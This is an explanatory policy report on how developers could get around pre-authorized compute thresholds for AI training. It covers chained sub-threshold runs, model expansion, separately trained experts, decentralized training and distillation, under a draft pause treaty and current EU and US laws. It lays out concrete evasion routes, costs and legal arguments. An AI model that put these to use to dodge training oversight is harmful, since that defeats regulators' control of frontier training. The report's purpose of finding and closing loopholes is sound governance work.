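# Run-splitting and other ways to exploit pre-authorized classes of AI training

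## What is a pre-authorized training class, and what counts as exploiting one?

A pre-authorized training class is a category of AI training that anyone may carry out without individual approval, provided the training meets stated conditions. The usual condition is that the training uses less than a certain amount of computing. Under individual licensing, by contrast, an authority reviews one named training run and permits or refuses it. Building rules often combine the two approaches, so that a homeowner can put up a garden shed without asking anyone but needs a permit for a house. A homeowner could exploit such rules by building four sheds with connecting doors to avoid applying for a house permit.

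A pause on frontier AI training, meaning training of the most capable general models of the day, would probably give some runs standing permission and require individual review of others. An authority that reviewed every run, including student coursework and hobby projects, would be overwhelmed, so drafters authorize small runs in advance as a class. A developer exploits the class by using that standing permission for training that the drafters meant to review or stop.

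No moratorium on AI training is in force. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, pledged in the autumn to keep seeking an international deal on AI security despite American resistance. Seven weeks later, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the EU was still only considering one. Evidence about how developers might get around a pause therefore has to come from draft agreements, milder laws that use the same measure, machine-learning experiments, and the record of banking and export control.

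### How developers train a model and count the work

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers. In pre-training, the developer starts with random values and trains the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the prediction error. Post-training is any training after pre-training. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

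During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that moment. Training can resume from a checkpoint the next day, on different chips, or at another company that has the file. Nothing in the mathematics marks where one training run ends and the next begins, so any legal rule about training runs has to define that boundary.

The standard measure of a run's size is its compute: the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. For the usual kind of language model a short formula gives a decent estimate:

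C = 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3 405B model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on some 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

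6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the same figure for the model.

Another method estimates compute from the hardware instead of the model, by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the running time, and the fraction of peak speed the chips actually achieved. The two methods should give the same result, but they often differ somewhat. Across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found an average difference of about a factor of 1.4, with a lot of scatter.

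Pre-training has historically used nearly all of the compute. The same study roughly estimates that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B used about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of the compute used for pre-training. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek spent around 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training, a shift that Erben and colleagues say they probably would not have foreseen a year earlier.

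### Why compute stands in for capability

Regulators care about what a model can do, but nobody can determine that from a training plan, so they use compute as a proxy. Scaling laws, which researchers have fitted to many training runs, show that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

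Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, gives six reasons for regulators to favour training compute as a measure. It tracks risk, it is easy to calculate, and developers know it before training starts. Outsiders such as cloud providers could check it without seeing trade secrets, and because compute costs money, a high threshold mostly catches rich organisations. The sixth reason matters most for a pause. Heim holds that the measure is hard to circumvent, because a developer who cuts compute to get under a threshold also ends up with a weaker and less risky model.

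A developer can stay below a compute threshold while using the same total compute, by structuring the training so that the rule never adds it all up. In run-splitting, the developer divides one training effort into several runs that each fall below the threshold. Erben and colleagues argue that every definition of counted compute gives developers a reason to build things that "comply technically while circumventing the spirit of compute accounting".

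Compute also becomes a less accurate stand-in over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less of it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that, for language models, these gains are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, a limit left unchanged for three years would by then allow models that would have needed 16 times as much compute when the limit was set.

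For reasons like these, both Heim and the law-journal article argue that a threshold should trigger closer scrutiny, not serve as the whole basis of regulation. A pre-authorized class fits poorly with that advice, because training below its limit receives no scrutiny and regulation depends entirely on where the limit is set.

### A draft pause in detail

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers argue for halting the race towards superintelligence, has published the full text of a treaty to do so. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) imagine a coalition led by the United States and China, with an international technical body to run it. They concede that the political will does not exist and call their numbers guesses, but the text is specific enough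 to test.

The draft lets anyone train a model without approval or oversight if the training uses less than 10²² FLOP, which it calls the "Monitored Threshold". This is the simplest kind of pre-authorized class. By the 6ND formula, 10²² FLOP is enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion tokens. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to do that much computation. That assumes the chips run at peak speed; at 40% of peak, they would take about two and a half weeks. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident.

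For a training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer needs what amounts to an individual licence. Before the run begins, the technical body receives a report, an estimate of the compute, and access to all the training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing while at the facility, and either side can refuse. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can ask for checkpoints and halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

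The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the "Strict Threshold", which is low by the standards of recent models. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art of August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Llama 3 405B took 38 times the limit. The draft also limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP, mainly to prevent large upgrades to existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and no treaty can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

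A training run can be permitted because of its purpose as well as its size. The technical body may grant carve-outs for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for anything else that its director-general deems safe, subject to an American or Chinese veto. Some carve-outs could allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. Others could create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which is close to another pre-authorized class defined by purpose instead of size.

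Much then depends on how "training run" is defined. The draft defines one as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" through gradient-based or other learning methods, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. This definition covers many kinds of work, but it leaves unclear where a run ends and whether two runs on the same weights are counted together.

The draft does close another gap. Chips work faster in shorter number formats, so a developer might try to report less compute by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. The draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so switching doesn't lower the reported compute.

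The draft backs up its limits on training runs with a limit on hardware. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s (16 "H100-equivalents", in the draft's unit) must be in a declared, monitored facility. A cluster at that limit would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the forbidden runs are impractically slow on any single unmonitored cluster. However, the same cluster would cross the 10²² FLOP line in one to three weeks.

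### Thresholds in law today

Laws already use compute thresholds, but for less strict purposes. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set the first, at 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. The most important thresholds are now in four statutes.

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
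| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, cumulative (2025 text) | Presumption of systemic risk; duties to notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Duties began in August 2025; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Disclosure of governance and risk practices; reporting duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
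| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Published safety framework and transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours | Amendments signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Filed disclosure statement; incident reports within 72 hours; published framework and yearly independent audit | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |

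Lawmakers amended the EU's AI Act in 2026, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The 10²⁵ figure comes from the text that Erben and colleagues analysed, and they recommended raising it to 10²⁶ because it caught too many older models. The threshold is also only a presumption, and the EU's AI Office can classify a model below it as a systemic risk. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists powers to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

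The three American laws are very similar. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California counts the compute used in the original run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how amendments brought New York's act into line with California's. Illinois followed the same model and added the first mandatory outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In New York and Illinois, the heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

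All four laws impose duties once a model crosses the threshold, but none bans training above it. Illinois's law comes closest to requiring a licence. From January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers details such as the company's names, offices and principal owners, so it is closer to a registration than to a review of a training run.

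This limits what anyone can learn from how companies behave under these laws. A developer has more reason to stay below 10²² under a pause, where doing so might save the whole project, than to stay below 10²⁶ in California, where it avoids some disclosure. If nobody games the Californian threshold, that is weak evidence about what would happen under a ban.

### Avoidance, evasion and honest mistakes

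Suppose the MIRI draft is in force and a developer wants to train a model that takes 3 × 10²² FLOP, three times the limit of the free tier. The developer could split the work into four runs of 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, each starting from the previous run's checkpoint, without asking permission. This would be avoidance, which means obeying a rule's wording while getting around its purpose. The developer could instead train the model in one run and record it as 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. This would be evasion, which means breaking a rule and hiding the breach.

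A developer can also cross the 10²² FLOP threshold by accident. For example, it might estimate with the 6ND formula that a run will need 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, then calculate from the hardware logs afterwards that the run used 1.1 × 10²². The two methods ordinarily differ by a factor of about 1.4, which is enough here to move the run into the tier that requires inspectors. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which would reduce the typical discrepancy to a factor of about 1.18. With a hard threshold, some developers would still break the rule by accident.

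No single remedy works for all three. Inspections and penalties deter a developer who falsifies records, but they do little about the four-run plan if that plan is lawful. In that case, the drafters have to change the wording of the rule.

Whether a workaround counts as avoidance or evasion depends on how the rule is drafted. Article V of the MIRI text forbids parties to break up or reassign chips in order to bring a cluster below the 16-chip limit, even if every resulting group of chips is small enough. Article IV, which governs training, has no matching clause for runs, so there is a reasonable argument that the four-run project is legal.

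An inspector could answer that Article I bars any activity that materially advances towards superintelligence, and that Article II presumes this aim in unauthorized training that violates the limits. But the presumption applies only once a limit has been violated, and the two sides would be arguing about whether four small runs violate a limit on one run. Article I supports the inspector's case better, but its language is general, and states interpret such language differently when it suits them.

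### What a class rule has to define

How easily a pre-authorized class can be exploited depends largely on how the rule defines four things: the unit counted, the period over which it is counted, whose activity counts, and which purposes qualify.

A compute limit could apply to a run, a model or all of a company's computing. MIRI's training limits apply to runs. The American state laws apply to models and use cumulative counting, which means that compute from later modifications is added to that of the original run and the total is compared with 10²⁶. The four-run project above comes to 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP if each run is counted separately, or 3 × 10²² FLOP if the runs are added together.

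The period a limit covers also matters. If a limit applies to each run but not to each month or year, a developer can finish one permitted run on Friday and start another on Monday. The MIRI draft sets no period for runs in its free tier. Cumulative counting avoids this problem by adding up a model's training for as long as the developer keeps changing it, but it works only if somebody can say when a modified model has become a new one. Erben and colleagues warn that continuous and multi-stage training is already making it less clear what counts as a discrete run.

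It matters which person does the training because a company can create other companies. Both the Illinois act and the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) define an affiliate as a person who controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with another. Both count affiliates' revenue toward the $500 million test. But their definition of a frontier model, which adds up compute, does not mention affiliates. It refers to modifications that "the developer" applies, and leaves unclear whether fine-tuning by a sister company counts.

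Purpose is the hardest of the four to define. The MIRI draft lists medical technology as a possible carve-out and leaves the technical body to set its boundaries. A developer could honestly describe a large language model as a tool for reading clinical papers, even though most of what it learned for that task would be just as useful for reading anything else. Inspectors could at least examine the training data for runs above 10²² FLOP. The draft requires no report for smaller runs, so a purpose test for them would depend on the developer's own description.

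## Can one large run be split into several permitted runs?

Under the MIRI draft, a developer does not have to report a training run below 10²² FLOP and may do as many such runs as it likes. A developer could try to exploit this by training the same model in many short runs, one after another, by training pieces of a model separately and joining them at the end, or by spreading a single run over dozens of small sites that work at the same time. These methods would produce models of different quality, and they are treated differently under the draft's wording.

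### One run after another

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes how a developer could split a large training job into consecutive workloads, each below the threshold and each starting from the previous one's partly trained weights. Seferis and Fist consider this the most straightforward and economically feasible way to get under a threshold, because it changes the logistics of training but barely changes the technical side.

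Splitting a run should give the same result as one long run, provided the developer saves everything the training algorithm needs. Besides the weights, that includes the algorithm's running record of recent adjustments, the position in the training data, and the position in the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each stage. Large runs already stop and restart often. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that Meta's Llama 3 405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and that data centres recover from such failures by restarting from recent checkpoints. Splitting a run into a hundred pieces would add 99 stops, which the developer could schedule for convenient times.

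A hundred runs of 10²² FLOP add up to 10²⁴, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. (An exempt run has to stay slightly under 10²², so strictly the developer would need 101.) Scher and colleagues work out how long one such run takes on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that nobody has to declare. They assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of the chips' peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic:

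16 chips × (1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

A hundred of these runs take 730 days, or two years. With 16-bit arithmetic at the same share of peak speed, the runs take twice as long. The table extends the calculation to other totals and to a cluster a hundred times larger, assuming the larger cluster is equally efficient.

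| Total compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Runs of 10²² | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,600 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Upper edge of the draft's free tier | 1 | 7.3 days | 1.8 hours |
| 10²³ | The draft's limit for a post-training run | 10 | 73 days | 18 hours |
| 10²⁴ | The draft's ban | 100 | 2 years | 7.3 days |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 | 300 | 6 years | 22 days |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3 405B | 3,800 | 76 years | 9 months |

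The limit on runs is the same in both right-hand columns, and all of the delay comes from the limit on hardware. A developer needs two years to reach the banned level with 16 chips but about a week with 1,600, and each run along the way is small enough to be exempt. A rule that limits single runs therefore works only if a second rule limits clusters or somebody adds the runs up.

The MIRI draft does have the second rule. A cluster of 1,600 H100s would have to sit in a declared facility, where monitors checking the chips' activity would probably notice a hundred short runs on the same model. It is less clear whether they could object, since each run is exempt and the draft doesn't settle whether the runs count as one. An inspector could point to the draft's definition of a training run, which includes large-scale hyperparameter searches. Such a search consists of many separate trainings with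 different settings, so the definition evidently counts some groups of trainings as one run. The developer could reply that a search is a single job, whereas each of the developer's runs had finished before the next began.

It is unclear whether needing two years on undeclared chips would make the plan pointless. Scher and colleagues call it "somewhat impractical" to reach 10²⁴ FLOP that way. Two years falls between the two figures that Seferis and Fist use. They assume that a developer wants a new frontier model within about 18 months, and they count a safeguard as effectively safe if it stretches the work to three years or more, because the state of the art will have moved on by then.

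That reasoning also weakens during a pause, which is meant to stop the state of the art from advancing. A developer who finishes two years late loses much less if nobody else has advanced. If some research continues despite the ban, the slow developer may even gain, because it can adopt better methods between runs. The chips cost around $500,000, which a small company could afford.

Buying a second undeclared cluster doesn't shorten the wait, because run 51 can't start until run 50 has finished and produced its checkpoint. To finish sooner, the developer has to make more training progress in each run or find a way to train in parallel.

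### Enlarging the model between runs

A developer can get more out of each run through model expansion, which involves training a small model, copying its parameters into part of a larger one, adding new untrained parameters, and continuing to train. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, compare this to adding blank grey matter to a brain that has already learned something. Model expansion saves compute in the early stages because, by the 6ND formula, a model with half as many parameters needs half as much compute per token.

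Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20% to 76%, depending on the technique. The range comes from several separate studies:

- One method saved 44.7% of the compute for BERT-Base, an early language model from Google, and 22.5% for GPT2-Medium, an early one from OpenAI. In both cases it started from a model half the size.
- Another study reported savings of up to 22%, and a third about 52%.
- The method behind the 76% figure achieved it on DeiT-B, which classifies images. On language models it saved 39.2% (BERT-Base) and 59.9% (a small GPT model).

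So the top of the range doesn't describe language models. The named models also have at most a few hundred million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Llama 3 405B. Pistillo and Villalobos caution that the researchers who ran such experiments did not set out to measure savings of this kind. These results don't show that a 60% saving would carry over to a model a thousand times larger, though some saving seems likely.

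Even if the claimed savings are taken at face value, expansion yields far less than splitting. A 20% saving makes a given amount of compute go 1.25 times as far, a 60% saving 2.5 times, and a 76% saving a little over four times, while a chain of a hundred runs multiplies the permitted compute by a hundred.

Expansion raises a problem that plain splitting doesn't. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on an expanded model that would have needed 1.2 × 10²⁵ if trained from scratch. Even with every run counted, the total is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but the model is as capable as one trained from scratch above it. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower threshold for expanded models: 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU and 5 × 10²⁵ in the United States, or 2 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ if regulators want to account for the full 76% saving. To apply these thresholds, a regulator would need to know how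 the developer built the model as well as how much compute it used.

### Training parts separately and joining them

A developer can save time, though not compute, by training several parts of a model at once and joining them later. This suits mixture-of-experts models, in which a small routing network sends each token through only a few of the model's parts, called experts. Developers normally train the experts together, but in Branch-Train-MiX (Sukhbaatar et al., 2024) they train each one independently and then combine them with a final round of fine-tuning.

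Thirty unconnected clusters of 16 H100s could each train one expert for a week, using just under 10²² FLOP per cluster. A developer could then combine the thirty sets of weights and fine-tune the result on one cluster for another week, in a run of the same size. The total is 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in about two weeks, whereas a chain of 31 runs on one cluster would take seven and a half months. The final run is also substantial. If the combined model uses 10 billion parameters per token, 10²² FLOP is enough for about 170 billion tokens of joint training.

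The plan's legal position is surprisingly good. Under the MIRI draft, chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if their owners have networked them "to perform workloads together". The thirty clusters exchange nothing while they train, so a developer could argue that they are separate. An inspector could answer that the draft covers "any set of AI chips" above the 16-chip limit, connected or not. The developer would then quote Scher and colleagues' own commentary, which describes clusters as sets of interconnected chips.

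How good the model would be is much less certain. Seferis and Fist mention independently trained experts as one possible way to split a run, and write that nobody yet knows whether such approaches would work for frontier models, or how efficiently. Independently trained experts can't learn from one another, so each has to learn many of the same things, such as grammar and common facts. Thirty runs of 10²² FLOP would therefore probably produce a considerably weaker model than one run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The experts also need a common starting model, or they can't be combined, and if the developer trains that model in a single exempt run, it will be weak.

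Some developers merge models more simply, by averaging the weights of several versions trained from the same checkpoint. This works best when the versions haven't diverged much, which suggests averaging them often during training instead of once at the end.

### Many small sites training together

Low-communication training is a way to split one large run into several permitted runs. It avoids the constant exchange of data that ordinary training on many chips involves. In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes its own batch of text and works out how to adjust the parameters. All the groups then pool their adjustments before any of them takes the next step. This exchange is quick inside a data centre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that over a home internet connection uploading 60 megabits per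 second, each exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days. The run would need some 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a way around this in 2023, called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Every site begins a round with the same parameters, θ. Site number r trains alone on its own share of the data for, say, 500 steps and ends up with slightly different parameters, θᵣ. It then sends out only the overall change:

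Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

The sites average these changes and all move to the same new parameters, with a factor α that sets how far they move:

θ(new) = θ − α × (average of all Δᵣ)

If α is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. The sites then begin another round. With 500 steps per round, they communicate 500 times less often, and Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss of performance. Later methods also compress each message, for example by sending only the largest changes and storing them in fewer bits.

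Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, which makes training less efficient, and the drift grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight does as much harm as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

This has quickly become practical. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay that seems to date from autumn 2024, suggested that a developer could stay under a facility-level threshold by splitting a run into perhaps three or four parts, but doubted that this would ever be possible. The early experiments that Seferis and Fist describe used four servers of eight chips each and models of up to about a billion parameters. Public runs have since grown much larger.

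| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute by 6ND (FLOP) | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved sites |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone; about 17 sites at a time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone; 330 contributors' machines |

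Covenant-72B is the largest of the four. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 different participants joined and left during the run, coordinating through a blockchain. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, was 82%.

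Covenant-72B performs fairly well against models trained in ordinary data centres. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had almost twice as much training data. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, it scored 80.6% to Llama 2's 84.3%. The results were less even after developers tuned the models for conversation. The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 63.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, against 79% for K2, a centrally trained model of similar size. Lidin and colleagues concede that these comparisons aren't fully controlled, since the models differ in their data and training recipes as well as in where the chips were. The comparison models are also old. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as the sort of model people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024, and a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

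Pluralis-8B is a better test of how scattered hardware affects training, because Avraham and colleagues compared it with a centralised reference run. Most contributors used ordinary internet connections and consumer graphics cards too small to hold the whole model, so the system gave each machine a few layers and passed compressed signals between them. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. The model finished within a small margin of the reference run, but the network processed only 63% as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a cluster of H100s would have, so it needed about 1.6 times the capacity for the same work. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports a similar ratio for an early run on a model of 100 billion parameters, which trained at roughly 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre, though that figure doesn't measure the model's quality.

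Under the MIRI draft, all four runs in the table would have needed approval from inspectors. None would have reached the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, though Covenant-72B used about half that much compute.

That is reassuring when internet-based runs are compared with the frontier, but less so when they are compared with the limit under a pause. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the largest internet-based runs about 1,000 times behind the frontier. They had been growing about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models, so they would need more than five years to catch up even if both trends held. Epoch AI doubted that such networks would gather enough chips to do so this decade. But under a pause, the developer would only have to pass a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and Covenant-72B was within a factor of two of it. Epoch AI also expected frontier companies to ignore internet training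 because they can afford to build data centres, but a pause would take that option away for large runs.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates the cost of crossing the thresholds with hardware in small, scattered clusters. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft these clusters would get around. The estimates come from a simulator fitted to published experiments and allow up to two years for training. They include a "quality-adjusted" figure, which is the compute a well-run data centre would need to produce an equally good model.

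| Threshold passed (FLOP) | Where it applies | Estimated hardware cost | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The lowest threshold looks cheap to pass, and the developer loses almost nothing in quality. Returns fall sharply at higher thresholds. The third row costs over 120 times as much as the second but provides only a little more than three times the quality-adjusted compute. A developer who spent $3.8 billion would have done 10²⁶ operations, but a data centre could have matched the resulting model with about a fifth as many.

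The top row is also the most reliable. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies training in parallel. The estimates extrapolate these results to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, released after Rahman first built the simulator, did somewhat better than predicted, but it used only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Rahman is confident that such training can cross the thresholds but considers the exact numbers above 10²⁶ very uncertain. The quality adjustment could be too high or too low.

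Training across many sites is legal today, and the groups behind these runs publicised them. Under the MIRI draft, doing it in secret would be evasion rather than avoidance. Chips that work together over a network count as one cluster, so a network with more than 16 H100s' worth of capacity must be declared, however small each site is. Training across sites also produces one set of weights in one continuous process, so it is a single training run on any reading and needs approval above 10²² FLOP.

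MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) notes that the draft already forbade such networks but concedes that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable", because the owner of one small site could deny that it belonged to anything larger. MIRI has since added a memory limit to the definition of a cluster. A set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s, now counts as a cluster even if the chips are slow. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many sites.

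### Adding the runs up

The direct way to address a chain of small runs is to count their compute together, as existing laws already do. Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act applies its threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation used for" a model's training. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes computation for activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's SB 53 likewise adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run.

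Earlier American rules were looser. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether President Biden's executive order counted the compute for an expansion together with that for the original model. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a modified model only if the original was already above the threshold. A developer could have started below the threshold and expanded the model past it without being covered. SB 53 doesn't have this gap, because it counts compute from the original run onward, whatever that run's size.

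Cumulative counting defeats the hundred-run plan, however long the developer pauses between runs. Training across many sites doesn't help either, because the location of the chips doesn't matter under either law. If a developer expands a small model, Pistillo and Villalobos think the EU would probably count both the compute used to train the small model and the compute used to expand it. Even with both counted, an expanded model could fall below the threshold and perform as well as a model above it.

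It is harder to tell how compute rules apply to models assembled from separately trained parts. The EU's wording probably covers them, because training an expert that ends up inside a model is plausibly part of the computation "used for its training". California's rule is written for one original run followed by modifications, but in a model built from thirty experts, any of the thirty training runs could be the original. A court might add up the compute from all of them, or it might pick one as the original and treat the rest as something else. Lawmakers could settle this by stating that a combined model's compute includes the compute of every model that went into it.

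Recital 111 also leaves a small loophole because it describes enhancement before deployment. A developer could release a half-trained model, continue training it, and argue that the later work no longer counts. The argument is weak, since Article 51(2) contains no such cut-off and a recital only helps to interpret the article. But a developer whose whole project was at stake under a ban might well try it.

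A cumulative rule would have closed the gap in the MIRI draft. If the 10²² FLOP limit applied to a model's whole history, the 99 runs after the first in the chain would all need inspectors' approval. Article V bans breaking up chip clusters and also forbids parties to rotate small stockpiles of chips among sites to defeat monitoring, but none of the draft's 15 articles contains a similar rule for runs.

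The closest provision is in Article VIII, on restricted research. It covers decentralised training methods that would enable the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and "training methods specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds in Article IV". The work behind Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B could easily fall under the first phrase. The second seems not to cover a chain of small runs, despite its wording, because the article restricts research. Restarting from a checkpoint takes no research, and engineers have done it routinely for years.

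The coalition could fix this without renegotiating the treaty. Its technical body may propose changes to technical definitions, including what counts as a training run, and a change stands unless the United States or China vetoes it. In an emergency, the body's director-general can also change the FLOP thresholds immediately, for thirty days. That wouldn't help much, because if the free tier were lowered to 10²¹ FLOP, a developer would only need to split the training into a thousand runs instead of a hundred.

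## How much capability can a small permitted run take from a larger model?

A developer can get more capability out of a single permitted run by using distillation, which means training a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student's run doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher, so a limit on single runs doesn't count it. A regulator can't treat distillation as suspicious in itself, because frontier companies routinely distil their own models into smaller versions that are cheaper to run, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges.

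### What the student learns from

A model learns more from each token of text in distillation on full probabilities than in ordinary pre-training. Suppose a training text reads "She poured the coffee into her cup". Ordinary pre-training raises the probability of "cup" and lowers everything else, so it treats "mug" and "Tuesday" as equally wrong. In distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's whole prediction at that point, which might be 60% "cup", 30% "mug" and almost nothing for "Tuesday".

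Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the quantity that this training reduces. In simplified form, it is:

loss = −Σ p(a) × log q(a)

The sum runs over every token *a* in the vocabulary, p(a) is the teacher's probability for that token, and q(a) is the student's. Ordinary training is the special case where p is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the others.

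To get full probabilities, a developer normally has to run the teacher, which requires its weights. The teacher could be the developer's own model or one whose weights are public. Companies that sell access to closed models mostly return text, with at most a few of the top probabilities.

Training a student model on a teacher's written answers requires only the text of those answers. The developer sends the teacher questions, collects the replies, and fine-tunes the student to reproduce them. This gives the student one answer per question instead of the teacher's full range of predictions, but anyone with an account can do it.

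Many recent models write out long step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and a student trained on these reasoning traces can learn the method as well as the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way. DeepSeek had R1, which has 671 billion parameters, write long solutions to a large set of problems. It kept only the correct solutions and used them to fine-tune existing Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. This doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, but the teacher's owner has to show the reasoning, which owners of closed models often hide.

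In kickstarting, a related method from reinforcement learning, the student learns both from a teacher's demonstrations and from rewards for doing the tasks well itself. The rewards don't depend on the teacher, so the student can keep improving after it matches the teacher.

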